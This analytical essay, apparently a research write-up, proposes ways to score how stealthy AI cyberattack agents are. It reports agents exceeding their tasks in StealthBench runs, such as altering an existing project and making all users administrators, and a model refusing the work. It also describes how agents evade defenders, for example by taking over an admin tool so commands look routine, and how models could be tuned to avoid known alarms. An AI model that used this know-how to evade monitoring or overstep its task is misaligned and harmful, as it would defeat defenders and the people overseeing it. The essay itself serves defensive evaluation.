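| Actions on fabricated findings | Requests for things that don't exist but that the agent treated as real | Account numbers from outside the victim's organisation |
| Traces left behind | Differences between each machine before and after | A new administrator called backdoor-admin |
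| Departure from normal activity | How rarely each account does what the agent made it do | Calls to AI models from a stolen account |

A raw count of alerts favors agents that give up early, because they set off very few. Suppose one agent finishes 4 steps with 8 alerts and another finishes 20 steps with 20 alerts. The second agent set off more alerts in total but half as many per step. The laboratory should merge duplicate alerts before counting, since one password-guessing program can cause thousands that an analyst would treat as a single event.

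Time to first alert is simple to record, but averaging only the runs in which the attacker was detected makes it look easier to detect than it was. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attacks with Claude Opus 4.6 on the same technology company and healthcare and government networks that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had used, again against AI defenders. The defender detected the attacker in 13 runs, after a median of 30 minutes. It never did in four runs (the study's text gives three, but its list of results has four), and the other three gave no usable time. If the four undetected runs count as slower than all the others, the median rises to 35 minutes. The study also counts the first alert, log entry or response as detection. These can be hours apart, so a laboratory should record each separately.

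An early alert doesn't guarantee an effective response. In one of these runs, the defender noticed the attacker after eight minutes and still lost all 12 machines, including its own. In another, it noticed within 21 minutes, but its hasty changes to the network caused five incidents. The attacker's record is the best source for when the attack ended, because it shows when the agent last reached a new machine or file. The laboratory also needs a run without a defender for comparison, because a network's internal barriers can stop an attack without the defender's help. On the healthcare and government network, they stopped nearly all of the attacks, including one that the defender never noticed.

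A range's builders know every account, machine and password on it, so software can flag each request for something that doesn't exist. The laboratory can then tell a fabrication from a deliberate guess by checking what the agent claimed to know in its notes. The score should count only fabrications that the agent acts on. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, models searched the institute's own cloud platform for weaknesses. An engineer found that many of the flaws they reported from the source code were less serious than the models suggested or couldn't be exploited. Such mistakes waste an attacker's time, but a defender sees nothing until the agent tries to exploit one of the supposed flaws.

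A trace is anything an investigator could find after the attacker has gone. In the AWS case, Brucato and Clark also list a new key pair for logging in to machines and a network rule that admitted traffic from any address. Comparing the system before and after the attack would reveal all of these, but a human investigator might miss some. The laboratory could also give an investigator a fixed number of hours with the system and count the traces they find.

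Departure from normal activity needs a definition of normal. One option is to score each action by how surprising it is:

surprise = −log₂(share of ordinary days on which this account does this)

If the freight company's administrator logs in to the customer database on half of all days, the login scores 1. If the website's account logs in on one day in 1,000, the login scores about 10. An action an account has never taken would score infinity, so the laboratory has to set a maximum.

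This measurement works only on a network with ordinary activity, and Help Net Security notes that Zero Energy had no real users. The score also depends on the organisation. Brucato and Clark call it a red flag when someone uses an AI model that nobody else in the account uses, but the same request is routine at a company that builds products on that model. A serious intrusion can still get a low score. In eight of Balassone and colleagues' ten runs on the technology company's network, the attackers took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage their machines, and used it to send commands that looked like ordinary administration.

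### A separate score for the provider

These measurements don't cover what the model's provider sees. A laboratory could score that too, for example by measuring the share of attacks that the provider's filters flag and the number of requests before the first flag. It should keep this result separate from the target-side score, because an attacker can run a model privately.

Suppose a provider flags 90 percent of attacks and the target independently notices 20 percent. Together they miss 8 percent, so the combined detection score would be 92 percent. If the attacker runs a downloadable model on private hardware, only the target can detect the attack, and the score drops to 20 percent. For an attacker with a stolen key, the score would be somewhere in between, because the provider can still read the requests.

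The provider's score also needs a test with the safeguards on. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do but leaves the provider's side untested. Dawson and Wood excluded Claude Opus 5 from their StealthBench ranking because it refused the work. A content filter also appears to have kept GPT-5.6 Sol from taking any action in 50 of its first 70 runs, so they tested it again through a programme for approved security users. Both decisions are reasonable in a study of how agents behave once they start, but the refusals and blocked runs would have been the results in a test of provider visibility.

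### Stealth scores already in use

StealthBench is a working example of stealth grading. It tested eight models on 14 small web applications, with 771 usable runs. The agents solved the task in 68 percent of runs. They solved it cleanly, without giving themselves away, in 44 percent of all runs, and solved it but gave themselves away in 25 percent (the two figures add up to 69 because of rounding). The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved the task cleanly in 54 percent of its runs.

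The three AI judges all agreed on 88 percent of the runs, so the scoring is fairly consistent, but this doesn't show that a defender would have noticed the same things. Dawson and Wood haven't yet compared the verdicts with those of human experts or security products, and all three judges are models that also took the test.

Some of the scoring rules measure harm more than visibility. In one task, the agent could prove a flaw by creating a test user, which the judges considered clean, or by changing an existing user, which they considered reckless. Creating a test user is better behaviour for a hired tester, but on a monitored network it might be easier to notice than a change to an existing user.

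StealthBench also reports how stealthy each model was when it succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Arcee's Trinity Large scored highest, at 0.84, but solved only 41 percent of its runs. Kimi K3 solved 92 percent and scored 0.58. Trinity may not be the more careful of the two, since 33 of its 40 clean successes came from four tasks that most models solved cleanly. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both models solved.

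Balassone and colleagues instead put a defender on the network and record when it reacts. This gives more realistic detection times but no judgement about individual actions. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI's plans for the next version of Zero Energy include stronger isolation and two different starting positions. Those changes will show more about how a model gets in, but not whether defenders would notice.

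### Hiding from defenders or outrunning them

An attacker can also succeed without stealth by finishing before the defenders respond. Mathur quotes AISI as writing that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team".

A simple model separates avoiding from outpacing. Let alerts arrive at an average rate of r per hour, and let defenders act on each one with probability p. Once they act, they need time D to stop the attacker, who needs time T to finish. If T is no longer than D, the attacker always finishes, because even a response to the first alert comes too late. Otherwise, the attacker finishes only if the defenders ignore every alert in the first T − D hours. Alerts that someone acts on arrive at a rate of r × p, which gives:

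P(finish) = exp(−r × p × (T − D))

Suppose defenders act on one alert in five and need 30 minutes to respond. A fast attack that sets off 30 alerts an hour for 8 minutes causes 4 alerts on average and always finishes, because it ends before defenders can respond. A slow attack that sets off 0.1 alerts an hour for 100 hours causes 10 alerts on average. Its chance of finishing is exp(−0.1 × 0.2 × 99.5), or about 14 percent.

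The slow attack produces 1/300 as many alerts per hour as the fast one, but it usually fails. The fast attack is not stealthy, since defenders have about a 55 percent chance of acting on at least one of its alerts, but it finishes before they respond. The fast attacker would therefore score higher on a test that records only success and lower on one that records only alerts per hour.

The two attacks also call for different improvements in defence:

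| Defence | Fast attack finishes | Slow attack finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on 20% of alerts, responds in 30 minutes | 100% | 14% |
| Acts on 20% of alerts, responds in 5 minutes | 74% | 14% |
| Acts on 40% of alerts, responds in 30 minutes | 100% | 2% |
| Acts on 40% of alerts, responds in 5 minutes | 55% | 2% |

The model assumes that alerts arrive independently and at a constant rate, that defenders are equally likely to act on each one, and that every response takes the same time and succeeds. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't react to the defenders and gains nothing until the attack is complete. Real attacks break all of these assumptions. For example, scanning produces a burst of alerts at the start, and an attacker who is stopped halfway through copying a database keeps the data already copied.

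The attack's length depends on the goal as well. The eight-minute cloud intrusion lasted eight minutes only if the goal was administrator rights.

The two models that solved Zero Energy took far too long to finish before a 30-minute response. According to Help Net Security, the median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Under this statistical model, a 15.4-hour attack has an even chance of finishing if defenders act on an alert once every 21.5 hours on average, and a 42.6-hour attack has the same chance if they act once every 61 hours. These estimates are rough because the agents spent part of the time on research and building tools, which may not have set off any alerts. An operator who already knew a route through a similar network could also finish much sooner.

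### How selection distorts the known cases

Field cases could help to choose realistic values for tempo and alert rates, but they are a skewed sample. Suppose there are 100 AI-orchestrated campaigns, of which 40 are fast and 60 are slow, and that defenders are ten times as likely to discover a fast one:

| Type | Campaigns | Chance of discovery | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 50% | 20 |
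| Slow | 60 | 5% | 3 |

Fast campaigns make up 40 percent of all campaigns but 87 percent of the known cases (20 of 23). Someone who read about all 23 would conclude that AI attackers are nearly always fast.

Collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't correct this. With 230 known cases, the share would still be about 87 percent. The reader would need to know the chances of discovery, which can't be calculated from the known cases alone. Three known slow campaigns would suggest a total of 60 if defenders find 5 percent of them, but 300 if they find only 1 percent. A laboratory can supply part of the missing information by launching equal numbers of fast and slow attacks on a range and counting how many of each its defenders notice.

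Even among the accounts that Anthropic had caught and banned, Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk actors were "not always the loudest".

### Whether noisy campaigns mean noisy models

The argument that AI attackers are noisy because the known AI campaigns were noisy depends on several premises, and some are weaker than others.

First, the known campaigns must have been noisy, and whether they were depends on who was observing them. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests to its provider, but Anthropic's accounts don't mention any target that noticed the group before Anthropic did. The attacks on FortiGate firewalls were discovered because the attacker carelessly left a server open, which made no noise on the victims' networks. The Hugging Face breach was noisy by any standard, but those agents weren't trying to hide from defenders.

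To be evidence of how stealthy the models are, the noise must also have come from the models and not from the people using them. Operators largely choose the tempo. Someone who attacks 30 organisations at once has chosen speed over caution, but could have used the same model to work through one target over several weeks.

However, several weaknesses in these operations are hard to blame on the operators. The AWS intruder kept switching addresses and identities, which suggests a serious attempt to avoid being tracked. If a model supplied the dummy account numbers, those numbers undermined its operator's efforts to hide. GTG-1002's operators didn't want Claude to report passwords that failed.

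StealthBench gives better evidence on this point because its prompts didn't mention stealth or speed. Dawson and Wood describe agents doing things that no operator had asked for. Some treated a limit on the number of requests as an obstacle to get around, although it could have been a warning to stop. One agent solved its task harmlessly and then altered an existing project. Another made all five users administrators and then deleted them.

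An operator might be able to correct these habits, though. Balassone and colleagues told their agents to imitate five state hacking groups, including some known for careful concealment, and none of the agents disguised their traffic or removed evidence of their activity. But the instructions described each group's usual methods, and the researchers leave prompts focused on stealth to future work. The results therefore show how noisy Opus 4.6 is when staying hidden isn't its main instruction. Operators do seem to care about hiding, since Guru and colleagues found that 84 percent of the banned accounts had used Claude for some form of defence evasion, most often to disguise malicious files.

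Later models must share the same weaknesses too. Capability can change quickly, even between versions of one model, as AISI found with Mythos Preview, but stealth may not improve at the same pace. GLM 5.2 solved more StealthBench runs than any other model but gave itself away in 36 percent of all its runs. That result compares models at one moment and doesn't predict how their successors will behave. If developers or attackers start to train models for stealth, these weaknesses could disappear within a version or two.

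Finally, the undiscovered campaigns must resemble the known ones. This is the weakest premise, because discovery itself favours noisy campaigns.

The argument therefore fails as a claim about what AI attackers can do, but the cases do support the narrower claim that some models used in 2025 and 2026 had habits that could expose an operator who didn't correct them. A laboratory can measure how much correction is possible by giving the same model the same target under three instructions: a neutral one, one to finish quickly, and one to avoid notice. If the model is much quieter when told to avoid notice, most of its noise under the other instructions was avoidable. The noise that remains is a better estimate of the model's limits, at least with that scaffold.

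### Choosing the defender

Critics can object that every stealth score depends on the defender. In AISI's search of its own cloud platform, one basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing that the autonomous agent did, while a more advanced system detected some of its aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. The same agent would have looked perfectly stealthy or careless depending on which system the test used.

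Balassone and colleagues' results on the technology company's network show a less orderly difference. The attacker was Opus 4.6 throughout, and only its persona and the defender changed:

| Persona | Time until Opus 4.6 detected it | Time until alias2-mini detected it |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes |
| APT29 | 2 hours 1 minute | 35 minutes |
| APT41 | 21 minutes | Never |
| APT44 | 49 minutes | 2 hours |
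| Lazarus Group | Never | Never |

Neither defender was consistently faster, so no simple adjustment could convert one column into the other. Each combination ran only once, and chance probably explains some of the differences.

A laboratory can deal with this objection by testing every attacker against the same few defenders and publishing how it set them up. The description should include the software versions, the detection rules, which logs are on, how many analysts are working at what hours, and what they may block without asking. It should also include how many false alarms the defender raises on a normal day, because a defender could get a perfect detection rate by treating everybody as an intruder. One configuration might represent a small company with default settings, and another a bank with analysts on duty all night.

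Human baselines would make the scores easier to interpret. Suppose an agent sets off 12 alerts per step against a strict defender and 4 against a lenient one, while skilled human testers with the same tools and instructions set off 3 and 1. The counts depend heavily on the defender, but the agent sets off four times as many alerts as the humans in both tests. The laboratory would need to check this ratio for each defender configuration because it won't always stay the same. For example, a defender with a rule for recognising a popular AI attack framework could catch the agent and ignore the humans.

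These remedies have problems too. Human testers are expensive and differ from one another, so a baseline from two or three people would be unreliable. Commercial security products can change during a test, as Microsoft Defender did in the trials with NodeZero. Open-source tools fixed at one version are easier to reproduce, but over time they become less like what companies use. The laboratory could rerun an old attacker whenever it updates the defender to see how much of a change in scores comes from the defence.

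Publishing the configurations also lets developers tune a model to avoid those alarms. A laboratory could keep one comparable configuration secret and check whether the scores hold on it. If an agent sets off fewer alarms than the human testers under the published configurations but more under the secret one, it has probably learned to avoid the published alarms specifically.
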